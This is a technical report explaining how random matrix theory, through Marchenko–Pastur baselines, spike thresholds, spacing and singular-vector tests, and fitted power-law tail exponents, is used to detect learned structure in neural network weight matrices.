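# Heavy-tailed weight spectra as statistical signatures of learned organization in neural networks

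## Weight matrices, eigenvalue spectra and the random baseline

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists mostly of a table of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. It changes almost nothing else, so whatever the network has learned must be in those tables.

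Outsiders often get a model's weight matrices and little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most publicly released models as "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developers do not release the training code or datasets. Tests can be just as hard to obtain. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo in December, the scores it presented as most objective came from an internal benchmark built on tasks from the company's own businesses. Some releases are more open. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about the main phase of training, classified 14 releases as open source or reproducible and 27 as offering open weights with limited access to anything more.

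Someone who has only a model's weights may want to show that the model has learned something. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, cite this situation as a practical reason to want quality measures that use weights alone, since the usual measures need data that may be too large to process or that a company may never have released. Any such measure needs a way to reduce a large weight matrix to a summary that a person can inspect, and a description of how that summary would look if the model had never been trained.

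### From a table of weights to a spectrum

The weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M. (If a matrix is wider than it is tall, we swap its rows and columns, which does not affect anything below.) W turns a list of M numbers into a list of N numbers. It always stretches or shrinks some set of M perpendicular directions while keeping them perpendicular, and the M stretching factors are its singular values.

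The same information sits in a smaller table, the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N, which has M rows and M columns. To get the entry in row j and column k of X, multiply column j of W by column k, entry by entry, and take the average of the N products. Along the diagonal this gives the mean square of each column. Off the diagonal it measures how far two columns rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of X are the squared singular values of W divided by N, and the set of them is the spectrum. (Some papers skip the division by N. That rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the shape of the histogram alone.)

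A small example shows how correlation between columns changes the spectrum. If a weight matrix has columns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), their entrywise products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero. X therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both eigenvalues equal 1. Swapping the second and third entries of the second column makes the two columns identical. Every entry of X is then 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

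The swap moved two numbers in the table without changing their values. The eigenvalues still add up to 2, because their sum equals the sum of the squared entries of W divided by N, which doesn't depend on how the entries are arranged. Rearranging the entries can change how that total is divided among the eigenvalues. When columns have a lot in common, much of the total is in a few large eigenvalues.

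A real layer may have 1,000 columns, which makes 499,500 pairs of columns to compare. The spectrum summarizes these pairs in 1,000 eigenvalues, which can be plotted in one histogram.

### What chance alone produces

Even when a table's entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1, the eigenvalues of X spread over a wide range. If the average product of every two different columns were exactly zero, the table would behave like the first toy matrix. X would be close to the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its eigenvalues would all be close to 1. But in a table with N = 4,000 and M = 1,000, the average product of two unrelated columns is typically about 0.016 in size. Each of these accidental correlations is negligible, but there are nearly half a million of them, and together they give the eigenvalues a standard deviation of about 0.5.

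Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the shape of that spread in 1967. Their law needs only two numbers: the aspect ratio Q = N/M and the variance σ² of the entries. As the matrix grows with Q held constant, the histogram of eigenvalues settles onto the curve

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between a lower edge λ₋ and an upper edge λ₊, and it is zero everywhere else. The edges are

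λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)².

For the 4,000 by 1,000 table, Q is 4 and 1/√Q is 0.5, so with σ² = 1 the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. The curve peaks near the lower edge, at about 0.45. In a histogram with bins 0.1 wide, roughly 85 of the 1,000 eigenvalues fall in the bin around 0.45, about 62 in the bin around 1 and about 21 in the bin around 2. No eigenvalues should be above 2.25.

The edges depend on the ratio of the matrix's sides, not on its overall size, so a 16,000 by 4,000 matrix has the same edges. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) includes simulated histograms for matrices of that size and for squarer ones, plotted against the theoretical curve. For σ² = 1, a square matrix has edges at 0 and 4, the widest range the law allows. A matrix a hundred times as tall as it is wide has edges at 0.81 and 1.21.

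The law holds exactly only for an infinite matrix. In a finite one, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for the size of this fluctuation, which shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/3) and is about 0.009 in the worked example. An eigenvalue of 2.26 would therefore be unremarkable, but one of 3 would need an explanation other than chance.

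Before training, a network with a standard initialization satisfies the law's assumptions, because the common Glorot and He schemes draw every entry in a layer independently, with mean zero and the same variance. Glorot initialization uses the variance 2/(N + M), which is 0.0004 for the example layer. This moves the edges to 0.0001 and 0.0009 without changing the shape of the curve. The choice between a normal and a uniform distribution makes little difference, because for large matrices a wide class of distributions with the same variance leads to the same curve.

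Martin and Mahoney trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and found that the spectrum of one 512 by 512 layer departed from this baseline during training. Before training, the eigenvalues stopped sharply at about 3.2 (on a scale without the division by N). Afterwards, most of them still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several lay well above it, the largest at about 7.2.

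### Light and heavy tails

A spectrum can differ from the random baseline by having spikes above a sharp edge. In many larger networks, the spectrum has no sharp edge, and the upper end of the histogram thins out gradually over a long range. Statisticians call this a heavy tail.

Human height has a light tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the populations of the largest and smallest towns in the United States is at least 150,000. City sizes roughly follow a power law, which means that the density at size x is proportional to x^(−α) for some exponent α. Doubling x then divides the density by the same factor, 2^α, at every x. That factor is 4 when α = 2 and 16 when α = 4, so a smaller exponent makes a heavier tail. For a bell curve, the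 factor grows with distance from the mean. Going from two standard deviations to four divides the density by about 400, and going from four to eight divides it by more than 20 billion.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, a statistical paper on the sizes of attacks, illustrates how absurd a power law would look in something as familiar as human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with about the real average, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

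The Marchenko–Pastur curve has no tail beyond its upper edge, whereas a heavy-tailed spectrum has no natural boundary between ordinary and large eigenvalues. A heavy-tailed spectrum still has a largest eigenvalue, because a layer has only M eigenvalues, so "heavy" describes how the histogram falls over the range it covers.

### Disorganized and organized complexity

The contrast between a random matrix and a trained one has a precedent in *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948), an essay on which complicated systems the statistical methods of physics could handle. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, used the term disorganized complexity for systems like a huge billiard table with millions of colliding balls. Nobody could trace a single ball, but statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second, and the answer becomes more precise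 as the number of balls grows. Similarly, a life insurer can predict well how many customers will die in a given period without knowing when any one of them will.

Weaver pointed out that the averages work only while the balls move "helter-skelter". If the balls start in a line parallel to one rail and move along exactly parallel paths, they never collide with one another, and the statistical predictions fail even though the number of balls is the same. He thought such methods were unsuited to much of biology and economics for a related reason. What makes an evening primrose open, or what sets the price of wheat, depends on many factors "interrelated into an organic whole". He called these problems of organized complexity and held that they needed something more than "the mathematics of averages".

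A random matrix is a nearly pure example of disorganized complexity. The matrix in the worked example has four million entries, each unpredictable, yet two numbers are enough to draw the histogram of its eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney accordingly describe random matrix theory as a kind of central limit theorem for matrices, by analogy with the theorem that sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) draw the natural inference that deviations from the Marchenko–Pastur curve measure how much additional structure a matrix has.

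A deviation from the curve shows that at least one assumption behind it has failed, but that failure need not be interesting. Two identical columns produce a large eigenvalue, yet they are no more complex than Weaver's parallel balls. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) points out that independent entries can also give a heavy-tailed spectrum, without any arrangement, if they themselves follow a sufficiently heavy-tailed power law. The same paper reports that trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra even though their individual weights are not heavy-tailed, so the tail comes from the relationships among the weights, as in the toy example.

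Weights can be statistically dependent on one another even before training. For example, some engineers initialize a layer with perpendicular columns of equal length, which makes all its eigenvalues equal and its spectrum very different from the random curve. This report therefore uses "organization" to mean only dependence among a network's weights that training produced and that the network's performance relies on. The spectrum provides direct evidence about the dependence, but other evidence is needed to show that it came from training and that the network uses it, such as a comparison with the initial weights or a measurement of performance after the dependence is removed.

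### Detecting, quantifying and interpreting

Examining weights for organization can involve any of three tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others. One is detecting organization, which requires showing that a spectrum departs from the random baseline by more than chance would explain, then ruling out uninteresting reasons for the departure. Detection has a yes-or-no answer, and statistical tests exist for the first step.

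To compare how organized two layers or two models are, researchers need a number that rises or falls with the amount of organization. Nobody has an independent measure of organization to check such a number against, so researchers check it against model quality, meaning performance on data not used in training. But a number could correlate with quality for reasons that have little to do with organization.

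Interpreting organization means identifying which features of the input the dependence responds to, or which computation it carries out. Eigenvalues alone seem unlikely to reveal this. If the second column of the toy matrix were the negative of the first, the eigenvalues would still be 2 and 0, although the relation between the columns would be reversed. Batterman and Woodward separate interpretation from the question of why networks perform well on new data, and they allow that the statistical patterns a network uses may not correspond to categories that people recognize. If they are right, a measure of organization could be sound even where no interpretation is available, but it would have to be validated in some other way.

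Martin and Mahoney's work on heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR) has gone furthest in detecting and quantifying learned organization in network weights. According to their theory, training builds correlations into the weights, which appear as heavy tails in the eigenvalue spectrum and are associated with better performance on new data. Their main measure is the tail exponent α, fitted to the upper end of a layer's spectrum.

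## Testing whether a trained matrix is still random

The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the histogram of a random matrix's eigenvalues. Random matrix theory also predicts the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues and the distribution of the singular vectors' entries. Training can change one of these features without changing another, so a matrix may pass one test for randomness and fail another.

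Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, ran several such tests on the same image classifiers. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and downloaded three larger ones (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19) already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started by assuming that a weight matrix holds no information, and counted departures from the predictions for a random matrix as evidence against that assumption.

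### The bulk and its edge

Comparing a trained layer with the Marchenko–Pastur curve requires the variance σ² of the layer's random part. The variance of all the entries includes whatever training added, so researchers instead adjust σ² until the curve fits the bulk of the histogram. Thamm and colleagues also let the upper edge vary, so the fit in effect determines what share of the spectrum is treated as random. After training, one of their layers had a nearly unchanged bulk with some larger values above it, the same pattern that Martin and Mahoney found.

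A bad fit is evidence against the matrix's entries being independent with a common variance, but a good fit is only weak evidence that they are, because a curve with an adjustable edge can match the bulk of the spectrum even after training has changed it.

Counting the eigenvalues above the edge gives a more specific test, but the cut-off needs a small margin above the edge because the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) takes this margin from the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes that fluctuation. Accepting a false alarm in one random matrix out of ten moves the cut-off for the 4,000 by 1,000 example only from 2.25 to about 2.254.

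### How strong a learned component must be

A layer can contain a learned component and still show no spike. The simplest case is a noise matrix Z plus a single pattern,

W = Z + θuvᵀ,

where u is a list of N numbers and v a list of M numbers, both of length 1 as vectors. The entry of uvᵀ in row j and column k is the j-th number in u times the k-th number in v, so every column is a multiple of u, and mathematicians say that the table has rank one. The number θ sets the pattern's strength. If the entries of Z have variance 1/N, no further division by N is necessary, and the eigenvalues λ are simply the squared singular values of W. With γ = M/N, the noise alone has its upper edge at (1 + √γ)².

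Any singular value s of W comes with two unit vectors a and b for which Wb = sa and Wᵀa = sb. Let p = v·b and q = u·a measure how far these vectors line up with the pattern. Substituting W = Z + θuvᵀ and rearranging gives

sa − Zb = θp·u and sb − Zᵀa = θq·v.

As long as λ = s² lies outside the noise spectrum, one can solve these for a and b, and then take the products u·a and v·b to get equations in p and q alone. Because u and v have no special relation to Z, every direction in the noise contributes about equally and the mixed terms average out to zero. What remains is

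q = θps·H and p = θqs·G.

Here G is the average of 1/(λ − λᵢ) over the M eigenvalues λᵢ of ZᵀZ. H is the same average for ZZᵀ, which has those M eigenvalues and N − M zeros, so H = γG + (1 − γ)/λ. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling pq leaves θ²λGH = 1, or

γλG² + (1 − γ)G = 1/θ².

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives a second equation for G, namely γλG² + (1 − γ)G = λG − 1. A spike at λ therefore requires λG − 1 = 1/θ².

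The quantity λG − 1 is the average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ). It shrinks as λ moves away from the noise, so above the bulk it can't exceed its value at the edge, which is 1/√γ. If 1/θ² is larger than that, no λ above the edge satisfies the equation. **A spike appears only if θ² > √γ.** When it does, G = (1 + θ²)/(θ²λ), and putting this back into the Marchenko–Pastur equation gives the spike's position:

λ = (1 + θ²)(γ + θ²)/θ².

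Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved a general form of this result in 2012. Their theorem also gives the overlap between the learned direction v and the spike's eigenvector. In the form Nishikawa and colleagues use, the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 − γ(1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + γ)). In the worked example, the ratio γ is 1/4, so the threshold is θ² = 0.5 and the edge is at 2.25.

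| Strength θ² | Position of the spike | Squared cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | at the edge, 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.375 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

For 0.4, the formula gives 2.275, slightly above the edge, but no eigenvalue appears there because the condition fails. The zeros in the last column are limits for very large matrices, but the theory is also accurate at modest sizes. In simulations by Nishikawa and colleagues with two planted patterns, the overlaps for 100 by 200 matrices were within 0.001 of the predicted values.

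The spike test can detect a pattern that is very small relative to the total noise. In the 4,000 by 1,000 example, the squared noise entries add up to about 1,000, and a pattern needs only about one two-thousandth of that total to reach the threshold. But the same result holds for any fixed number of patterns in unrelated directions, so the test can miss organization made of many weak parts. A layer could have ten such patterns at θ² = 0.4 and produce no spike, and no single eigenvector would line up with any of them.

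### Gaps between neighbouring singular values

If someone scatters 1,000 points independently along a line, many will land very close together. The singular values of a random matrix rarely do. Physicists know this effect, level repulsion, from the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, for which Eugene Wigner proposed a formula in the 1950s. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1 everywhere in the spectrum, a gap of size s has density

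(πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, called the Wigner surmise, fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with almost 10% for independent points.

Thamm and colleagues measured the gaps in 22 layers from eight trained networks and compared them with the surmise using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between an observed and a predicted cumulative distribution. The p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so the test did not reject the surmise for any layer at the 5% level. They also measured how much the number of points varies in longer stretches of the spectrum. If the points were independent, their number in a stretch ten average gaps long would have a variance of 10, whereas theory gives about 0.9 for a random matrix. In the trained layers, the variance grew with the length of the stretch about as slowly as random matrix theory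 predicts.

They took these results as a sign that most of a trained layer is still random. But passing the spacing test excludes little, because the Wigner surmise holds for a very wide class of random matrices, whatever the shape of their histograms. The test does reject some matrices, such as one with random numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has gaps like those of independent points. In the same paper, the team subtracted a layer's initial weights from its final ones, which leaves only the changes that training made. The gaps in this difference matrix also followed the surmise, although its histogram did not have the Marchenko–Pastur shape, so a matrix produced entirely by training can pass the test.

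### Entries of the singular vectors

In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector behave like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution. Testing a layer's singular vectors against it uses information that the eigenvalues don't contain, and each vector can be tested separately.

Thamm and colleagues found that most vectors in the fully connected layers passed the randomness test, and those that failed had the largest singular values. A second measure, which rises when a few entries dominate a vector, also indicated non-random vectors at the largest singular values. One convolutional layer had non-random vectors at its smallest singular values too, but this result is less certain because the layer had only 300 usable vectors.

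The same group found roughly the same boundary with this test as with the fit of the bulk. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) examined the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its singular vectors began to fail the Porter–Thomas test at a singular value of about 2.3, and 14.3% of them lay above that boundary. The fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve ended at about 2.

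A vector that passes the randomness test may still contain something the network learned. Staats and colleagues trained networks on photographs with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. The networks stored much of what they memorized at intermediate singular values, where the vectors still looked random. The test also misses a learned direction whose entries follow a bell curve, as they may when a network learns to copy another whose weights are random.

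### Shuffling the entries

A spike can come from unusual entries or from ordinary entries in an unusual arrangement. The shuffle test distinguishes these causes by randomly permuting all the entries of W and recomputing the spectrum. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys any relation between columns. If the spikes disappear and the histogram returns to the Marchenko–Pastur curve, they came from the arrangement, but if they survive, they came from the sizes of the entries.

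A single very large weight can produce a spike that survives shuffling. In the 4,000 by 1,000 example with entries of variance 1, an entry of size c acts as a rank-one pattern with θ² = c²/4,000, so it produces a spike once c exceeds about 45. An entry of 100 gives an eigenvalue of about 3.85 wherever the shuffle puts it. HT-SR researchers call such a spike a correlation trap. The heavy tails described in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* should not survive shuffling, because they don't come from the sizes of the entries.

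A spike that disappears after shuffling does not prove that the columns were correlated. Suppose half the columns in the example have variance 1.8 and half have variance 0.2, with every entry independent. The largest eigenvalue is then at least about 3.3, and a full shuffle lowers it to 2.25. Shuffling within each column separately would leave the eigenvalue unchanged, showing that the unequal variances caused the spike. Shuffling also cannot distinguish structure created by training from structure already present at initialization.

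### Networks that learn with almost unchanged weights

A network can learn a task while its weights barely change, which researchers call lazy learning. In rich learning, the weights change a great deal. Thamm and colleagues produced both kinds of learning in one small network by multiplying the outputs of its final layer by a constant. With a large constant, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so training can end with the weights close to their initial values. They then ran their tests on the second hidden layer.

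| Learning regime | Test accuracy | Singular values | Non-random singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 52.7% | many above the bulk | at both ends of the spectrum |
| Typical | 55.2% | some above the bulk | at the largest values only |
| Lazy | 50.4% | almost the Marchenko–Pastur curve | none |

The regimes differed in the histogram and the vectors but not in the spacing tests, which all three layers passed. The network that departed furthest from randomness did not perform best, which is a reason not to use the size of the departure as a measure of quality.

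The network relied on the changes training had made to the lazy layer. When the team restored the layer's initial weights, test accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. By the definition of organization used here, this drop is a fair sign that the layer had some, though every test on the final weights missed it. The team found it in the difference matrix, where subtracting the initial weights had removed most of the noise and left a random bulk with a few large singular values whose vectors were not random. The subtraction is possible only when the initial weights are available.

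### Deleting parts of the spectrum

Researchers test which parts of a spectrum a network relies on by deleting some singular values and measuring how much performance drops. A matrix is the sum of M rank-one matrices, each scaled by one singular value. Setting a singular value to zero removes its rank-one matrix from the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

In the filtering paper, Staats and colleagues removed singular values, starting with the smallest. In a convolutional layer of a small network trained with correct labels, they could remove about 90% before training accuracy dropped sharply. When the network was trained with completely random labels, accuracy dropped sharply after they removed about 30%. The largest singular values alone accounted for accuracy on new photographs, as they also did in AlexNet and VGG19.

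If intermediate singular values mostly hold memorized errors, deleting them might improve a network. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, removing about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Noise also pushes learned singular values upwards. In the example with γ = 1/4, a pattern of strength 1.41 shows up at 1.84. The team used the detection formula to move the large values back down, and combining this with deleting the small ones raised the gain to as much as 6%. The method gave no improvement on test images for VGG19, which others had trained without deliberately corrupted labels. It also failed on networks that the team had trained far beyond the point of fitting every example, probably because information and noise had mixed in the spectrum.

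Any such deletion needs a cut-off, and different ways of fitting the bulk give different ones. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two methods on three kinds of image network. In the second layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, one method counted 95 of 512 singular values above the edge and the other counted 112. But cutting every layer of another network at either method's threshold gave the same accuracy, 76.3%. The values near the edge contributed little to performance, though including them would matter to anyone who used the count to measure organization. For handwritten digits, an easier task, the two counts in the second layer were 20 and 17. The study used networks for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected a power-law tail, so the agreement may not carry over to layers without a clear edge.

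Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, tried the idea on ViT-B/16, a larger and more modern image classifier. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. The team compared this usual method with a spectral method, which targets the part of each layer below the fitted edge, and trained the network briefly after each round of pruning. The original network scored 85.11%. With half the weights removed, it scored 81.67% under the usual method and 82.57% under the spectral method. With 70% removed, the scores were 67.44% and 71.53%. The spectral method had no advantage when 15% or less of the weights were removed.

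These results suggest that the Marchenko–Pastur fit gives some information about what can be removed from a network. But Berlyand and colleagues consider removing everything below the edge too coarse, and they don't claim that every direction there is noise. Their best method uses the fit to decide how much to prune in each layer, then restores some of the deleted weights. A network pruned this way scored 83.37% with half its weights removed. The share of the spectrum inside the bulk varied widely between layers of the same network; it was 99.73% in one layer and 73% in another.

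### Small singular values in transformers

In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, small singular values can be more than noise, although the results from image networks might suggest otherwise. The Leipzig group showed this in a later paper, *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which studied Bert, Pythia and Llama-8B. Some of these models' matrices had singular values below the lower edge of the random baseline as well as above the upper one.

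Singular values can fall below the lower edge only in rectangular matrices, because the lower edge for a square matrix is zero. Training can also store information in a rectangular matrix by shrinking a direction relative to the others.

The team divided the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. They measured the damage by perplexity, a score that rises as a language model gets worse at predicting text. Deleting the largest tenth did severe damage in every type. In two types that had values below the lower edge, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle, even though it changed the matrices less.

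A layer's inputs may explain why its small singular values matter. Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors with the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix, the overlap was more than 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.1 for the best match to a random vector. The overlap was much lower inside the bulk. If the inputs are large along some direction, even a small singular value there can noticeably affect the output.

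The small singular values seemed especially important after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. The team fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. According to the abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS version, also titled *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

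The transformer experiments support the claim that departures from the baseline mark important parts of the spectrum at both ends. They give weaker support to the team's inference that small singular values become vital only through fine-tuning. A model can use fine-tuning to compensate for losing these values only if they are removed beforehand, and the Pythia results show that some small values matter without any fine-tuning.

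### When a network relies on random weights

If deleting part of a weight matrix damages a network's performance, the network was relying on that part, but training did not necessarily put it there. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers of the same size. They trained every layer of one and froze the first two layers of the other at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network scored 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to random guessing.

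The frozen layers contained no learned organization, but the later layers had adapted to the specific random weights in them. Deletion experiments therefore need a comparison with untrained weights, just as spectral tests do.

Ideally, the comparison would use networks with the same design and initialization, some trained and some not. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, a post on a personal research site about work still in draft, argues that without such controls, structure that seems learned may already be present before training. The post describes a collection of 1,569 small trained networks built for comparison with random ones. In some of them, Henry used weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, to shrink the random part of the weights to a thousandth of its original scale, and accuracy changed by less than 0.008. Those networks could adjust during training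 as the random part shrank, whereas the partly frozen classifier lost its random weights after its other layers had come to depend on them.

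## Fitting a heavy tail and estimating its exponent

Counting spikes works only if the random part of a spectrum has a visible edge. The spectra of many large networks have no such edge, so any cut-off between noise and learned structure is arbitrary. Martin and Mahoney developed HT-SR largely to deal with these spectra, using the tail exponent α instead of a spike count.

Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Engineers usually add it on purpose, for example through weight decay. Martin and Mahoney hold that training also regularizes a network even when engineers add no explicit regularization, and that the shape of the spectrum shows how much. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, they call HT-SR an operational theory for guiding practice and warn that by "theory" they don't mean theorems.

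### From random-like to heavy-tailed

Martin and Mahoney treat each trained matrix as noise plus a learned part, W = W_rand + Δ. As Δ grows relative to the noise, the spectrum passes through five phases. They add a sixth for over-regularized layers and call the full set the "5+1" phases.

| Phase | Histogram of eigenvalues | Learned part Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve, with a sharp edge | absent or too weak to see |
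| Bleeding-out | fits the curve except for a shelf just above the edge | starting to separate from the noise |
| Bulk+spikes | sharp-edged bulk and a few isolated large eigenvalues | strong, but confined to a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | recognizable bulk with a blurred edge and many eigenvalues beyond it | complex, and only partly in the spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | no good fit to the curve; slow decline over a long range | much larger than the noise |
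| Rank collapse | a few huge eigenvalues and a pile at zero | most directions of the layer are lost |

A layer changes from random-like to bleeding-out when it crosses the detection threshold, θ² > √γ. A random-like layer may therefore still have learned something, as the lazy network had.

The phases describe finished networks as well as stages of training. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a 1990s network for reading handwritten digits, to 99.25% test accuracy. The spectrum of one 2,450 by 500 layer had a bulk that ended at about 3.5, a thin shelf up to about 5, and spikes reaching almost to 25. By contrast, in the 2012 network AlexNet, the bulk of the first fully connected layer decayed into a tail, and they found no acceptable Marchenko–Pastur fit for the second. They then fitted power laws to just over 100 layers of image and language networks. More than 80% had an α between 2 and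 4, and nearly all the rest were below 6. InceptionV3, an image network whose histograms had two humps, had unusually high values of 4.48 and 5.26.

They also produced all five main phases in a single layer of a small version of AlexNet by changing only the batch size, so a layer's phase can depend on how the network was trained as well as on whether its design is old or new.

The boundaries between phases are a matter of judgement, though, because the authors chose many of the bulk fits by eye. In one layer of the small AlexNet, they found nine spikes when they placed the edge to match the end of the bulk. When they matched the histogram just below the edge instead, 18 eigenvalues fell outside, which they say could be either 18 spikes or nine spikes and nine eigenvalues bleeding out.

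### Matrices with heavy-tailed entries

Martin and Mahoney modeled the heavy-tailed phase on random matrices whose independent entries follow a power law, with density proportional to 1/|x|^(1+μ) for large |x|. When μ is below 2, physicists call such a matrix a Lévy matrix. Its entries have infinite variance σ², so the Marchenko–Pastur law cannot apply.

The tail of such a spectrum comes from individual huge entries. An entry of size c, far larger than the rest, produces an eigenvalue of about c²/N, so the largest eigenvalues are distributed like squared entries. The chance that x² exceeds t is the chance that |x| exceeds √t, which falls as t^(−μ/2). The corresponding density falls as t^(−1−μ/2), and hence

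α = 1 + μ/2.

A Lévy matrix therefore has an α between 1 and 2. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) summarizes the supporting theorems. Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet proved that the spectrum converges to a fixed heavy-tailed distribution. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché proved that the largest eigenvalues are distributed like independent points with power-law tails, so the Tracy–Widom distribution does not describe them.

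For larger μ, an entry can make a spike only if it exceeds a multiple of √N. A matrix whose sides grow in proportion has on the order of N² entries, so the number of such large entries grows as N² · N^(−μ/2) = N^(2−μ/2). Above μ = 4 the exponent is negative, and a large matrix has no such entries. Between μ = 2 and μ = 4 their number grows, but more slowly than the number of eigenvalues; at μ = 3, for example, it grows as √N.

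Martin and Mahoney assign nearly all the trained layers they examined to this middle class. The entries of these matrices have finite variance, which is all the Marchenko–Pastur law requires, so outliers make up a vanishing share of the spectrum as the matrices grow. The heavy tail of the histogram is therefore an effect of finite size, although Martin and Mahoney list the spectrum as a power law even for infinitely large matrices.

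Finite matrix size can also make the fitted α differ from the value the formula gives for μ. For AlexNet's third fully connected layer, a random matrix with μ = 2.5 had a histogram similar to the trained layer's. The formula gives α = 2.25 for that μ, but the fitted value was 3.02. In simulations with 1,000 columns, the fit recovered the theoretical exponent well for μ below 2, deviated substantially from it for μ between 2 and 4, and became unreliable above 4.

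The heavy tails in trained networks come from how the weights are arranged, not from their sizes, so they don't imply that any weights are huge. Martin and Mahoney use the Lévy matrix only as a stand-in for a strongly correlated one, following a practice in statistical physics. The shuffle test would distinguish the two, because only the Lévy matrix would keep its tail. The match between the histograms is therefore an analogy, and the μ assigned to a trained layer doesn't describe the sizes of its weights.

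### How the exponent is fitted

Martin and Mahoney use a method that Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009. Suppose the tail starts at some λ_min and contains n eigenvalues. A power law over that range has density

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^(−α).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. Taking the logarithm of the product of the n densities gives

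n ln(α − 1) − n ln λ_min − α Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

and setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

**α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).**

In other words, α − 1 is one over the average logarithmic distance of the tail eigenvalues from the start of the tail.

If a tail has five eigenvalues, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and λ_min = 1, their logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. These add up to 4.97, so the estimate is α = 1 + 5/4.97 ≈ 2.0. Removing the 10 lowers the sum to 2.67 and raises the estimate to 1 + 4/2.67 ≈ 2.5. Estimates from real tails are less sensitive to a single eigenvalue. In a tail of 500 eigenvalues with α = 2, removing the largest would typically raise the estimate by only about 0.01.

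Where the tail starts matters much more. The method chooses λ_min as follows:

1. Take each eigenvalue in turn as a candidate for λ_min and compute α from the eigenvalues above it.
2. Compare the share of tail eigenvalues below each λ with the share the fitted power law predicts, 1 − (λ/λ_min)^(1−α).
3. Record the largest gap between the two, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Keep the λ_min with the smallest distance, and the α that goes with it.

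For the five eigenvalues above, the distance is about 0.17. It occurs just below 1.2, where the fitted curve puts 17% of the tail below that point but none of the five eigenvalues is that small. For AlexNet's three fully connected layers, the distance was between 0.019 and 0.053.

WeightWatcher, Charles Martin's open-source program, runs this search on every layer of a model. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used it on hundreds of published models. They consider the method very good for exponents between 2 and 4 and imprecise outside that range, especially above it.

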